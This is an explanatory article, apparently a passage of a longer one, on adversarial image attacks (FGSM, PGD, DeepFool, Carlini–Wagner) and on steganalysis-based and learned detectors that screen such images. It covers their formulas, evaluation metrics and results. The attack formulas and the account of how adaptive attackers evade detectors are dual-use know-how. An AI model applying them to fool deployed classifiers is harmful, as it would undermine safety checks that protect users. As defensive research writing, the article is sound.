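# Detecting adversarial images before classification: learned boundaries, pixel-dependence statistics and attackers who adapt

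## Adversarial images and what a screening detector does

An adversarial image is an ordinary picture that an attacker has altered slightly so that an image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into categories, gives it the wrong label. The alteration is often too faint for a person to see. A screening detector, one of the defences researchers have proposed, gives every incoming picture a suspicion score and rejects the picture if the score passes a threshold, without changing the classifier itself.

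In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) made the best-known adversarial image from a photograph of a panda that the neural network GoogLeNet labelled correctly. They added a faint pattern that changed the pixel values by about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. GoogLeNet then labelled the picture a gibbon, with high confidence.

Their explanation relies on the fact that neural networks largely add up their inputs, each multiplied by a weight. If an attacker changes each of n inputs by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum moves by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. A colour picture of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 inputs, so individually invisible changes add up to a large effect. Goodfellow and colleagues likened this to "accidental steganography" (steganography is the hiding of messages, for example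 in pictures), and one family of detectors borrows its tools from methods for finding such messages.

### Labels, boundaries and budgets

To a classifier, an image x is a list of numbers, one for each pixel and colour channel, on a scale from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 255. From these the network computes one number per class, Z₁(x), Z₂(x) and so on, which researchers call logits. A last step, the softmax, turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to 1:

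Fᵢ(x) = exp(Zᵢ(x)) / Σⱼ exp(Zⱼ(x))

Users read the softmax outputs as probabilities, and the label is the class with the highest one. The softmax keeps the order of the logits, so that class also has the highest logit. The classifier's boundary is the set of points where the two highest logits tie and the label is about to change. A trained detector has its own boundary, between the inputs it accepts as clean (unaltered by any attacker) and those it rejects as adversarial. The two boundaries are different surfaces, so an image can be close to one and far from the other.

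An attack counts as adversarial only if the altered image x′ stays close to x. The limit on the change is called the perturbation budget, written ε, and researchers mostly measure it in one of two norms. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, a common L-infinity budget is 8/255, or eight steps on the 0–255 scale. Changing all 3,072 values in an image by that amount gives an L2 norm of about 1.74. Changing one value from zero to full brightness gives an L2 norm of only 1 but exceeds the L-infinity budget by a factor of more than thirty. Carlini and Wagner (2016) concede in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that neither norm matches human perception exactly.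 Researchers use them because they are easy to compute and because a small value usually means that the two images look alike.

Attackers also have different goals. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack is harder because it has to produce a particular wrong label, such as "gibbon".

### The standard attacks

Four attacks recur in tests of detectors. All of them use gradients, which measure how fast some output of the network changes as any one pixel value rises.

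The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced with the panda, takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

J is the training loss, which increases as the classifier gives the true label y a lower probability. The formula moves every pixel value by ε in whichever direction raises the loss. On MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28 handwritten digits, with ε = 0.25 on the 0–1 scale, one network mislabelled 89.4% of the resulting images and gave its wrong answers an average probability of 97.6%. A detector that rejected only low-confidence answers would have missed many of these images.

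The iterated version takes many small steps and checks the budget after each. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, wrote it as

xₖ₊₁ = Clip(xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(xₖ, y))), starting from x₀ = x

where Clip pulls every pixel value back to within ε of the original, and α was one step on the 0–255 scale. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, they found that iteration makes finer perturbations than FGSM and, at moderate budgets, fools the classifier more often. Papers call this attack the iterated gradient sign method (IGSM), the basic iterative method or projected gradient descent (PGD). Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used the last name, and they began from random points inside the budget. For a handful of images they restarted the attack 100,000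 times each and found that the final losses clustered tightly. From this they conjectured that no attack working from gradients alone would do much better than PGD, which is why a test against PGD carries more weight than one against FGSM.

DeepFool, from Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, has no budget to spend and looks instead for the shortest way across the classifier's boundary. Take a classifier with two classes that decides by the sign of a function f, so that its boundary is the set where f(x) = 0. If f is linear, f(x) = w·x + b, the shortest path to the boundary is

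r = −f(x) w / ‖w‖₂²

A neural network is not linear, so DeepFool replaces f with its tangent at the current point, takes the step that would reach the boundary if the tangent were exact, and repeats until the label changes. With more than two classes, each step goes toward the nearest approximate boundary. Because the steps tend to end on the boundary rather than beyond it, DeepFool then increases the total change by 2%. The resulting images are therefore just past the classifier's boundary, which matters for any detector that measures distance to it.

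The Carlini and Wagner attack (CW) also looks for a small change, but it lets the attacker choose how far past the boundary to go. In its L2 form, with target label t, it solves

minimise ‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · ℓ(x′), where ℓ(x′) = max( max{Zᵢ(x′) : i ≠ t} − Zₜ(x′), −κ )

The difference inside ℓ is the highest logit among the other classes minus the target's logit. It is positive while another class leads and negative once the target leads. The outer maximum removes any reward for increasing the target's lead beyond κ, the confidence parameter. With κ = 0 the image is only just misclassified, while a larger κ produces a more confident misclassification but requires a larger change to the image. The constant c balances the two terms. The attack finds it by binary search, because the label never changes if c is too small and the image changes more than necessary if c is too large. Carlini and Wagner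 tried seven versions of ℓ and found a threefold difference in quality between the best and the worst, so small choices in an attacker's formula can determine how strong a defence appears.

### Hardening the classifier or screening its inputs

One response is to harden the classifier, usually by adversarial training, in which the developer trains the network on attacked images with their correct labels. Hardening lowers accuracy on clean (unattacked) images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 hardened models from the public leaderboard RobustBench with normally trained networks of the same or a closely related design. On clean images, the hardened models were on average 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points less accurate, depending on the dataset and the budget. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in the set labels 93.6% of clean images correctly and 75.28% under attack at 8/255, while the best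 normally trained model labels 99.5% of clean images correctly.

Screening is meant to avoid those drawbacks by leaving the classifier and its accuracy unchanged and adding a separate check. The task also seems easier. A hardened classifier has to identify the panda in the altered picture, while a detector only has to flag that the picture has been altered, without identifying what it shows. Carlini and Wagner observed in their review of the early detectors that researchers had turned to detection because labelling adversarial images correctly had proved so difficult.

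*Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) leaves a classifier fixed and trains a second network, a verifier, to judge its answers. On CIFAR-10 test images, the classifier is 93.0% accurate and the verifier 85.7%. The verifier's lower accuracy does no direct harm because it never supplies the label. Screening preserves the classifier's accuracy on the images it accepts, but the pair rejects 5.55% of clean images.

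### Scores, thresholds and error rates

Nearly every detector computes a score and compares it with a threshold. Vashagh and Razavi-Far's score is 1 minus the probability that the verifier, a second network, gives to the classifier's label, so a lower probability makes the picture more suspicious. Defenders usually choose the threshold by scoring a calibration set of clean images and taking a high percentile. If they use the 95th, 5% of those images score above it. *Feature Squeezing* (2017), an early detector that compares a classifier's answers on a picture and on simplified copies of it, set its threshold this way. So does *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026), a detector for models that handle both images and text. This method lets defenders set the threshold without guessing what future attacks will look like. However, the false-positive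 rate matches the chosen 5% only to the extent that later clean images resemble the calibration set, which is why the nominal 5% rate in the result above was 5.55% in practice.

At a given threshold, a detector has a detection rate, the share of adversarial images it rejects, and a false-positive rate, the share of clean images it rejects. A stricter threshold raises both. Plotting the detection rate against the false-positive rate over all thresholds gives the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve. The area under this curve, the AUC, is the probability that the detector scores a random adversarial image as more suspicious than a random clean one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

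AUC is convenient for comparing detectors, but it can mislead badly about any one of them because it covers all thresholds, while a detector in use runs at only one. When Vashagh and Razavi-Far attacked their verifier with a CW-style method on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, the AUC was 0.715, well above chance. Yet at a 5% false-positive rate, the verifier detected only 2.4% of the adversarial images, fewer than the 5% that rejecting one image in twenty at random would catch on average. Accuracy is no better a guide, since a detector with 60% accuracy could be useful because it never rejects a clean image, or useless because it rejects almost everything. Carlini and Wagner therefore ask for at least the detection rate at a 1% false-positive rate.

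The bypass rate is the share of adversarial images accepted by the detector, counting only images that fool the classifier. This restriction is important because rejecting a failed attack, though useful, does not prevent an error. Kurakin and colleagues call every output of an attack adversarial, whether or not it works, whereas *Feature Squeezing* separates failures from successes and normally reports its detection rate on the successes alone. Robust accuracy with detection is a stricter measure for the combined system. It is the share of images that the classifier labels correctly when clean and that the system either labels correctly or rejects at every perturbation within the budget.

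### When attacks are rare

Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 images, of which 100 are adversarial, and its detector has a 95% detection rate and a 5% false-positive rate. The detector rejects 95 of the adversarial images and 49,995 of the 999,900 clean ones, so about one rejected image in 527 is adversarial.

In general, if a share π of the inputs is adversarial, D is the detection rate and F the false-positive rate, then the share of alarms that are real, the precision, is

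πD / (πD + (1 − π)F)

On a test set that is half adversarial, the same detector would have a precision of 95%. Catching all 100 attacks would give the service only five more true alarms, while cutting the false-positive rate to 1% would remove almost 40,000 false ones. For true alarms to equal false ones, the rate would have to fall to about one clean image in 10,500. Axelsson (1999) made the same argument about software that detects computer break-ins, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. He assumed a million log records a day, 20 of them left by intruders, and calculated that even a detector that missed nothing would need a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be genuine.

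The same arithmetic applies in neighbouring fields. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) reports that if 1% of pictures in a stream were AI-generated, about nine in ten alerts from the detector ensemble it studied would be false. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) measured an AUC of 0.879 for a detector that would raise 12 false alerts for every true one if 2% of sessions were under attack. False alerts are less of a burden when a rejection only means asking a user for another photo than when it means sending 50,000 pictures to a human reviewer.

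### What the attacker knows

Detection rates also depend on who made the adversarial images. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner re-tested ten detectors and found that an informed attacker could evade all of them. They sorted attackers into three kinds according to their knowledge.

A zero-knowledge attacker does not know that a detector is present. To simulate this attacker, the tester runs a fixed attack (FGSM, PGD or, better, CW) against the classifier alone and counts how many of the resulting images the detector catches. A detector should withstand at least this test.

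A perfect-knowledge attacker has the parameters of both the classifier and the detector. Testing a detector against this attacker requires an adaptive attack, which seeks a wrong label and a low suspicion score together, typically by adding a term for the detector to the objective that the attack minimises. This term is hard to choose, and a poor choice leaves gradient descent stuck, which makes the detector look far stronger than it is. A failure is therefore good evidence for the detector only if enough effort went into the attack, but a success proves that the detector can be evaded at that budget.

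The limited-knowledge attacker falls between these, knowing the type of detector and how the defender trained it but not its parameters or exact training data. This attacker can exploit transferability, the tendency of an image that fools one network to fool another. To simulate the attack, the tester trains a substitute detector on separate data of similar size and quality, attacks the substitute with full access, and tries the resulting images on the real detector. Carlini and Wagner point out that this test is informative only when the detector stops fixed attacks but not fully informed ones. A detector that fails against the unaware attacker will also fail here, and one that resists the fully informed attacker will also resist an attacker who knows less.

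Their paper calls the limited-knowledge test "black-box", although the attacker may have full access to the classifier. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, a 2019 survey by Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, uses the term only for attackers who can observe just a model's outputs. A claim of black-box security can mean either, so the reader has to check which model was hidden from the attacker.

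Other kinds of evidence also fit on this scale of attacker knowledge. Testing a detector on attack methods absent from its training still addresses the zero-knowledge attacker, but one whose method the defender did not foresee. A mathematical proof that covers every perturbation within a budget holds against a perfect-knowledge attacker who stays within that budget. Reports from deployed systems concern real attackers, who may know anything from nothing to everything about the detector.

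## Pixel-dependence detectors and their results against fixed attacks

Goodfellow and colleagues likened adversarial images to "accidental steganography" to explain why classifiers fail, but the comparison also suggests a way to detect such images. Researchers in steganalysis, the detection of messages hidden in images, already had tools for finding changes too faint to see. These tools measure how pixels relate to their neighbours, because a hidden message disturbs that relation. *Detection based Defense against Adversarial Examples from the Steganalysis Point of View* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) applied two of these tools, SPAM and SRM, to adversarial photographs.

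### Why neighbouring pixels depend on each other

Most of a photograph consists of surfaces that change gradually, so a pixel usually has nearly the same value as the one beside it. In *Steganalysis by Subtractive Pixel Adjacency Matrix*, which introduced SPAM, Pevný, Bas and Fridrich (2010) estimated how often each pair of values occurs side by side in about 10,700 greyscale photographs. The common pairs formed a narrow ridge along the line where the two values are equal.

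The camera adds a second kind of dependence. Noise in the raw sensor reading is largely independent from pixel to pixel, but the camera then fills in missing colours, smooths out noise, corrects the colours and applies filters, which makes the noise in one pixel depend on the noise around it. A sender who hides a message changes the picture after this processing. In LSB matching, the method SPAM mainly targets, the sender raises or lowers pixel values by one at random so that their last binary digits encode the message. These changes don't depend on the neighbouring pixels, so they weaken the dependence the camera left.

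Like someone hiding a message in a picture, an attacker alters the picture after the camera has produced it. FGSM, for instance, often moves neighbouring pixels in opposite directions. But an attacker computes the perturbation from the classifier and the picture instead of drawing it at random, so it may not always be as rough as a hidden message.

### SPAM: how pixel differences follow one another

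SPAM, the subtractive pixel adjacency matrix, turns a picture into 686 numbers. The first step is to subtract each pixel from its neighbour. Going from left to right, the difference at row i and column j is

Dᵢ,ⱼ = Xᵢ,ⱼ − Xᵢ,ⱼ₊₁

SPAM does the same in eight directions: left, right, up, down and along the four diagonals. Subtraction removes most of the picture's content and leaves the fine structure, where small alterations show. It also makes the statistics manageable, because two neighbouring 8-bit values can form 65,536 pairs but only 511 differences. This loses little information, because Pevný and colleagues found that the difference hardly depends on how bright the pixels are.

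The second step keeps only differences from −3 to 3. Larger ones are too rare to estimate reliably from a single picture.

Next, SPAM records how the differences follow one another. It uses a second-order Markov chain, a model in which the probability of the next value depends on the two values before it:

M(x, y, z) = P(Dᵢ,ⱼ₊₂ = x, given that Dᵢ,ⱼ₊₁ = y and Dᵢ,ⱼ = z)

Each of x, y and z can take seven values, so each direction yields a table of 7³ = 343 probabilities. Finally, SPAM averages the four horizontal and vertical tables into one and the four diagonal tables into another, which gives 2 × 343 = 686 features. This averaging assumes that natural pictures have the same statistics when mirrored or flipped.

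Tests on LSB matching led to the choice of a short range and a long memory. A first-order chain, which uses only one previous difference, did worse with 578 features than with 162, although the 578 features covered a wider range of differences. The second-order chain did best on every collection of photographs, despite having the most features.

A row of greyscale pixels with the values 100, 101, 102, 102, 103 has the differences −1, −1, 0, −1. Both runs of three, (−1, −1, 0) and (−1, 0, −1), lie well inside the table. If an attacker with a budget of 2 adds +2, −2, +2, −2, +2, the row becomes 102, 99, 104, 100, 105, which a viewer could hardly tell from the original. But the differences are now 3, −5, 4, −5. Three of the four fall outside the modelled range, and neither run of three has its own entry in the table. Adding +2 to every pixel would have used the same budget but left all the differences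 unchanged. SPAM therefore responds to how much a perturbation varies from one pixel to the next, whatever its size.

### SRM: many predictions and what they leave over

*Rich Models for Steganalysis of Digital Images* (Fridrich and Kodovský, 2012) extends this idea with the spatial rich model (SRM). SRM predicts each pixel from its immediate neighbours and uses the residual, which is the prediction minus the actual value. A SPAM difference is the simplest such residual, with the neighbouring pixel as the prediction. Some of SRM's 45 predictors are linear, such as a weighted average of nearby pixels. The others take the smallest or largest of up to five linear residuals.

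In the row above, the two pixels beside the middle one average 101.5 and the middle pixel is 102, so the residual is −0.5. After the attack, the neighbours average 99.5 and the middle pixel rises to 104, so the residual is −4.5.

SRM then quantises the residuals. It divides each one by a step size, rounds the result to a whole number and cuts off anything beyond a limit T. The last step counts patterns of four adjacent quantised residuals, r, along the rows and columns:

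C(d₀, d₁, d₂, d₃) = number of positions where rᵢ,ⱼ = d₀, rᵢ,ⱼ₊₁ = d₁, rᵢ,ⱼ₊₂ = d₂ and rᵢ,ⱼ₊₃ = d₃

With T = 2, for example, a residual has five possible values, so there are 5⁴ = 625 patterns to count. Combining all the predictors with several step sizes gives 34,671 features, about fifty times as many as SPAM has, and computing them takes much longer.

### Weighting the pixels an attack is likely to change

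SPAM and SRM treat every part of an image alike, but many attacks change some pixels more than others. Liu and colleagues therefore used a modification probability map, which estimates which pixels an attack would change, to give those pixels more weight.

For FGSM and IGSM, the defender picks 100 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes at random. For each class, the defender computes the gradient that an attacker targeting that class would use, takes its absolute value at every pixel and rescales the values to between 0 and 1. The map is the average of the 100 results. For CW, the defender runs 100 complete targeted attacks and averages the sizes of the changes they make. DeepFool is untargeted, so its map comes from a single attack.

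Enhanced SPAM multiplies each transition by the map values of the four pixels involved. In enhanced SRM, a pattern of four residuals adds the largest of its four map values to the total, whereas in plain SRM it adds 1. Neither change affects the number of features.

The defender has to compute the map from the incoming picture, which may already be adversarial, but Liu and colleagues report that the maps of a clean image and its adversarial version are very similar. They say less about the computation required. To screen for CW with this map, a service would have to attack every picture it receives 100 times.

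The reasoning behind the map also fits some attacks better than others. It assumes that attacks are more likely to change pixels with larger gradients, but FGSM changes every pixel by the same ε regardless of gradient size. The map still improved detection of FGSM images, so that gain probably has another source. Perhaps the map helps because it adds information about the classifier to features that otherwise describe only the image.

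### How the detector decides

The features still have to become a verdict. A Fisher linear discriminant does this by finding the direction in feature space along which clean and adversarial training images lie furthest apart relative to their spread. If the two groups have means μ₀ and μ₁ and covariance matrices Σ₀ and Σ₁, which describe how the features vary together, that direction is

w = (Σ₀ + Σ₁)⁻¹ (μ₁ − μ₀)

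The detector computes w·f for a new image with features f and compares it with a threshold. With SRM, however, each covariance matrix would have about 1.2 billion entries, far too many to estimate from Liu and colleagues' 25,000 training images.

Steganalysts already had a solution to this problem. Kodovský and Fridrich (2011), in *Steganalysis in High Dimensions*, train many discriminants, each on a small random selection of the features, and take a majority vote. Typical settings are 30 to 150 discriminants with 300 to 3,000 features each. Each discriminant is weak, but they make different mistakes, which the vote tends to cancel. Chaumont and Kouider (2012) describe the method as a random forest with discriminants in place of decision trees.

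Cogranne, Sedighi and colleagues (2015), in *Is Ensemble Classifier Needed for Steganalysis in High-Dimensional Feature Spaces?*, found that a single linear discriminant performs as well as the voting detector if its training includes suitable regularisation, a penalty that keeps the estimates stable. Many steganalysts had assumed that the vote gave the detector a curved boundary, but a flat boundary in feature space was enough for steganalysis, and performance depended mostly on the choice of features.

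Liu and colleagues thought this design made the detector more secure. Attackers had beaten earlier detectors by following the gradients of the neural networks inside them, but counts and majority votes have no useful gradients. The 2018 abstract says such secondary attacks "cannot be directly performed" on the new detector, while the version for the computer-vision conference CVPR (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) says only that they are hard to perform. The 2018 paper left designing such an attack as an open problem, which *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (2021) solved for SPAM.

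### Results on ImageNet photographs

Liu and colleagues took 40,000 photographs from ImageNet and made an adversarial version of each by attacking VGG-16, a standard classifier. They used 25,000 for training, 5,000 for validation and 10,000 for testing. All the attacks were untargeted. For FGSM and IGSM, the perturbation budgets ranged from 2 to 8 on the 0–255 pixel scale. They ran CW with κ = 0, its low-confidence setting. They trained separate detectors for each attack and tested them only on that attack.

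The table gives the detection rate first and the false-positive rate second, both in per cent.

| Attack | SPAM | Enhanced SPAM | SRM | Enhanced SRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ε = 2 | 94.3 / 5.1 | 97.0 / 2.8 | 97.9 / 2.4 | 98.1 / 1.9 |
| FGSM, ε = 8 | 97.1 / 2.9 | 98.1 / 1.3 | 99.0 / 1.1 | 99.4 / 0.7 |
| IGSM, ε = 2 | 94.1 / 6.0 | 96.4 / 2.9 | 97.0 / 3.3 | 97.2 / 2.9 |
| IGSM, ε = 8 | 96.0 / 3.9 | 97.5 / 2.4 | 98.1 / 2.0 | 98.8 / 1.2 |
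| DeepFool | 84.8 / 14.5 | 86.3 / 11.3 | 94.9 / 5.6 | 95.3 / 5.0 |
| CW | 67.8 / 30.4 | 83.0 / 19.8 | 90.9 / 11.9 | 93.4 / 7.7 |

Even SPAM detects FGSM and IGSM images easily. DeepFool and CW images are harder to detect because those attacks search for the smallest change that fools the classifier. SPAM correctly classified only 68% of the CW images and 70% of the matching clean images, while enhanced SRM reached 93% and 92%. Much of that advantage comes from SRM's larger feature set, since plain SRM beats enhanced SPAM on both DeepFool and CW. Liu and colleagues also tested a detector by Lu, Issaranon and Forsyth that examines activity in the classifier's late layers. It did little better than chance, catching 51.9% of the CW images but also rejecting 46.7% of the clean ones.

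These results are strong for detectors that use no neural network to reach a verdict, but they apply to favourable conditions. The ensemble's default threshold minimises total error when half of all inputs are adversarial. If 100 of 1,000,000 incoming pictures were CW images, enhanced SRM at the threshold in the table would reject about 93 of them and about 76,700 clean pictures. Liu and colleagues do not report the detection rate at 1% false positives.

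A real defender also doesn't know which attack is coming. Liu and colleagues propose running a series of detectors, one for each common attack. But if a service rejected every picture that any of them flagged, their false positives would add up. With the four enhanced SRM detectors for FGSM and IGSM at ε = 8, DeepFool and CW, the combined false-positive rate would be at least 7.7%, and up to 14.6% if no two detectors flagged the same clean picture.

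Failed attacks may also have affected the figures. Liu and colleagues made 40,000 adversarial images from 40,000 photographs, so they apparently kept the adversarial images that failed to change the label. A one-step attack such as FGSM can fail fairly often at ε = 2, so the detection rate on images that do fool VGG-16 could be higher or lower than the one in the table.

### Why small images defeat the method

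Liu and colleagues concede that their detectors do not perform well on MNIST or CIFAR-10, because the images are too small. Small images provide few samples for SPAM's statistics. A row of 32 pixels has 31 differences and 29 runs of three consecutive differences, so a 32-by-32 image has 32 × 29 = 928 runs in each horizontal direction. SPAM spreads these over 343 table entries, an average of fewer than three per entry. A 224-by-224 image, the usual input size for VGG-16, has 49,504 runs, or about 144 per entry.

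With so few samples, the probabilities vary widely from one clean image to the next by chance alone. The standard error of an estimated probability shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so the estimates from the small image are roughly seven times noisier. This noise can hide the small shift an attack causes. The problem is worse for SRM, which would extract 34,671 features from a channel of 1,024 pixels.

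Most early work on detectors used MNIST and CIFAR-10, where attacks take little compute and results are easy to compare. But pixel-dependence detectors perform well only on larger photographs, so *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses* used ImageNet for its SPAM test, although the other defences it attacked did not need it.

### Whole pixel values

An image file stores pixel values as whole numbers from 0 to 255. Most attacks treat these values as continuous and may produce one such as 101.37, which an attacker has to round before sending the file. *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* (2019) therefore distinguishes real-valued adversarial images, which exist only inside a computation, from integer ones, which a deployed system could receive.

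If a tester doesn't round pixel values, a detector may recognize adversarial images by their fractional values, since clean files contain none. Rounding removes the fractions but also erases changes smaller than half a step, so the image may no longer fool the classifier. Because their attack makes such small changes, Carlini and Wagner rounded every image in their tests and counted an attack as successful only if the rounded version still worked. When rounding stopped an image from working, they could search nearby whole-number images for one that did, changing one pixel value at a time.

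Half of Liu and colleagues' attacks do not produce fractional pixel values. FGSM with a whole-number budget changes pixels in whole steps, as does IGSM with their step size of 1. DeepFool and CW produce fractions, and Liu and colleagues do not state whether they rounded them. SPAM's poor result on CW suggests that any remaining fractions did not make those images easy to detect, but they may have helped slightly.

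Bonnet, Furon and Bas (2020), in *Adversarial Images through Stega Glasses*, ran a similar test using only images with whole-number pixel values. They used 18,000 ImageNet photographs, 1,000 of them for testing, and attacked EfficientNet-b0, a more recent classifier than VGG-16. For three of the four attacks, they converted the results to whole numbers with a procedure that keeps the image adversarial and the change small. The fourth, DDN, already produces whole numbers. They trained every detector on FGSM images alone and set the false-positive rate to 5%.

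| Attack | SRM, brightness only | SRM, colour version | SRNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 72.0% | 83.3% | 93.5% |
| PGD (L2) | 65.0% | 81.2% | 93.3% |
| CW | 68.8% | 83.6% | 94.5% |
| DDN | 79.5% | 91.9% | 94.8% |

The ordinary version of SRM caught between 65% and 80% of the adversarial images, well below what Liu and colleagues had reported. Bonnet and colleagues could not reproduce those earlier results and suggest that the cause was either finer attacks or the conversion to whole numbers.

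For FGSM, finer attacks look like the better explanation, since Liu and colleagues' FGSM images also had whole values. Bonnet and colleagues increased the FGSM budget only until the label changed, and the resulting perturbations had an average L2 norm of 286 on the 0–255 scale. Changing every value in a 224-by-224 colour image by 2, the smallest FGSM budget in the earlier study, gives an L2 norm of about 776. Bonnet and colleagues' PGD perturbations averaged 84, equivalent to changing about 7,000 of the image's 150,528 values by 1. The comparison is less clear for CW, because the detectors had trained on a different attack, the classifier was different, and rounding may also have played a part.

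The last column of the table shows that the traces survive conversion to whole numbers. SRNet, a neural network designed for steganalysis, learns its own features instead of using a fixed list. It preserves fine detail by omitting the usual pooling steps, which merge neighbouring values. It caught more than 93% of the images from each of the four attacks, though it had trained on only one attack. Ordinary SRM's weak results are therefore due more to its features than to the images. The colour version of SRM did better with 18,157 features, about half as many as ordinary SRM, which suggests that some of the evidence lies in the relation between colour channels.

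### Handwritten digits and a misleading border

Schöttle, Schlögl and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples*, reached the same idea from multimedia forensics, the study of traces that editing leaves in pictures and recordings. They chose one of the simplest tools in steganalysis. It predicts each pixel as

½ × (sum of the four nearest neighbours) − ¼ × (sum of the four diagonal neighbours)

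The suspicion score is a weighted average of the differences between the pixels' actual and predicted values, with more weight on smooth areas, where prediction is easier. Schöttle and colleagues set the threshold at the highest score among 50,000 clean MNIST training images, and no clean image in their tests exceeded it. The method can handle small images because it combines all the pixels into one score and doesn't have to estimate hundreds of probabilities.

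They tested it with PGD on two networks by Mądry and colleagues, one trained normally and one hardened by adversarial training. On the 0–1 scale, the detector caught none of the attacks on the normal network at ε = 0.05, 52.9% at 0.1 and all of them from 0.2 upward. Attacks on the hardened network were much harder to catch, with detection rates of 4.7% at ε = 0.3 and 84.8% at 0.4. The adversarial images for that network change more pixels by similar amounts, like the hypothetical attacker who added 2 to the whole row, so they stay closer to the prediction.

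The hardened network still labelled most attacked images correctly at small budgets, and the detector caught most of them at the large budgets where the network failed. Together they either rejected or correctly labelled at least 96% of the attacked images at every budget tested. Schöttle and colleagues call this scenario a worst case for the defender, because the attacker knows everything about the classifier. But the attacker did not adapt PGD to the detector, so this was still a fixed attack.

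Small disturbances are also unusually easy to find in MNIST, because its digits sit on a plain black background where almost any change stands out. An earlier detector, which Hendrycks and Gimpel described in 2016, owed its success to this. It uses principal component analysis, which re-expresses images along new axes, ordered from most to least by how much the images in a collection vary along them. Clean digits had values close to zero on the last axes, whereas adversarial digits had substantial ones.

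Carlini and Wagner reproduced the difference and traced it to the borders of MNIST images. Each digit is centred inside a larger frame, so the pixels around the edge are almost always zero. The last 74 of the 784 axes consist almost entirely of these border pixels and account for less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variation in the training images. Typical attacks brighten the border slightly, which makes them detectable on those axes. On CIFAR-10, which has no such border, Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between clean and adversarial images. The detector relied on a peculiarity of MNIST, and an attacker could evade it by leaving the border unchanged.

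Schöttle and colleagues' result may depend partly on the same blank background. They did not test their predictor on photographs, where grass, fabric or sensor noise would make clean pixels much harder to predict. The ImageNet experiments are better evidence that attacks disturb pixel dependence in ordinary pictures.

### Recent detectors based on pixel statistics

By 2020, Bonnet and colleagues were calling SPAM and SRM outdated, and fixed lists of features have since become rare in new work. The idea behind them still appears in simpler and more elaborate forms.

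Corbino (2026), in *A Mimetic Detector for Adversarial Image Perturbations*, reduces it to a single number that requires no training:

T(x) = gradient energy of x / sum of the squared pixel values of x

Here "gradient" means the change in brightness from one pixel to the next and has nothing to do with the classifier. The gradient energy is roughly the sum of the squares of these changes. In the five-pixel row used earlier, the squared differences add up to 3 before the attack and 75 after it, while the sum of the squared pixel values rises by less than 1%. Corbino computes the changes with mimetic operators, numerical formulas that are as accurate at the edges of the picture as inside it, so the edges do not distort the score.

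The paper tests the detector on one photograph, a standard picture of peppers, with a budget of 16/255. FGSM made SqueezeNet classify the peppers as a doormat, and PGD made it classify them as a maraca. FGSM raised T to 4.1–5.0 times its clean value, depending on the operator, and PGD raised it to 1.9–2.2 times. A smooth wave of the same maximum height changed T by only about 1%. This control is the most useful part of the experiment because it confirms that T responds to the roughness of a change, not only to its size.

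One photograph cannot yield a detection rate or a false-positive rate. The threshold has to separate attacked pictures from all clean ones, and clean pictures differ greatly in roughness. A photograph of gravel could easily have more than twice the T of a photograph of the sky, and then doubling the sky's T would not make it stand out. Corbino describes how to set the threshold on a collection of clean images but does not report doing so. The attack budget is also twice the largest that Liu and colleagues used. PGD fooled the classifier more thoroughly than FGSM and raised T less. Corbino concedes that an attacker who deliberately kept T low could bring it close to its clean value, though the attack would then succeed less often or need a larger budget.

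*ForensicsSAM* (2025), a system for finding forged regions in pictures, also starts from the premise that adversarial noise deviates from natural image statistics, but does not specify which statistics matter. It trains ResNet-18, a general-purpose neural network, to score each picture between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be adversarial. The training compares three pictures at a time, two of one type (clean or adversarial) and one of the other. It pulls the network's internal descriptions of the matching pair together and pushes the third away, until clean and adversarial images form separate clusters.

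## Classifiers trained to separate clean from adversarial inputs

*ForensicsSAM* uses a neural network that learns what distinguishes adversarial images from clean ones. Four research groups proposed earlier detectors based on this idea between February and April 2017. These detectors differ mainly in what they take as input and are trained in nearly the same way.

The defender takes n clean images x₁, …, xₙ and runs a fixed attack A against the classifier to make an adversarial version A(xᵢ) of each. Clean images get the label 0 and adversarial ones the label 1. The detector outputs a number p(x) between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that x is adversarial. In the basic version, training adjusts the detector's weights to minimise the cross-entropy

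L = −(1/2n) Σᵢ [ log(1 − p(xᵢ)) + log p(A(xᵢ)) ]

This loss grows when p is high for a clean image or low for an adversarial one. After training, the detector's boundary is the surface where p(x) equals the chosen threshold. Training data is easy to produce because the attack generates adversarial images whose labels the defender already knows.

### Detectors that take the pixels as input

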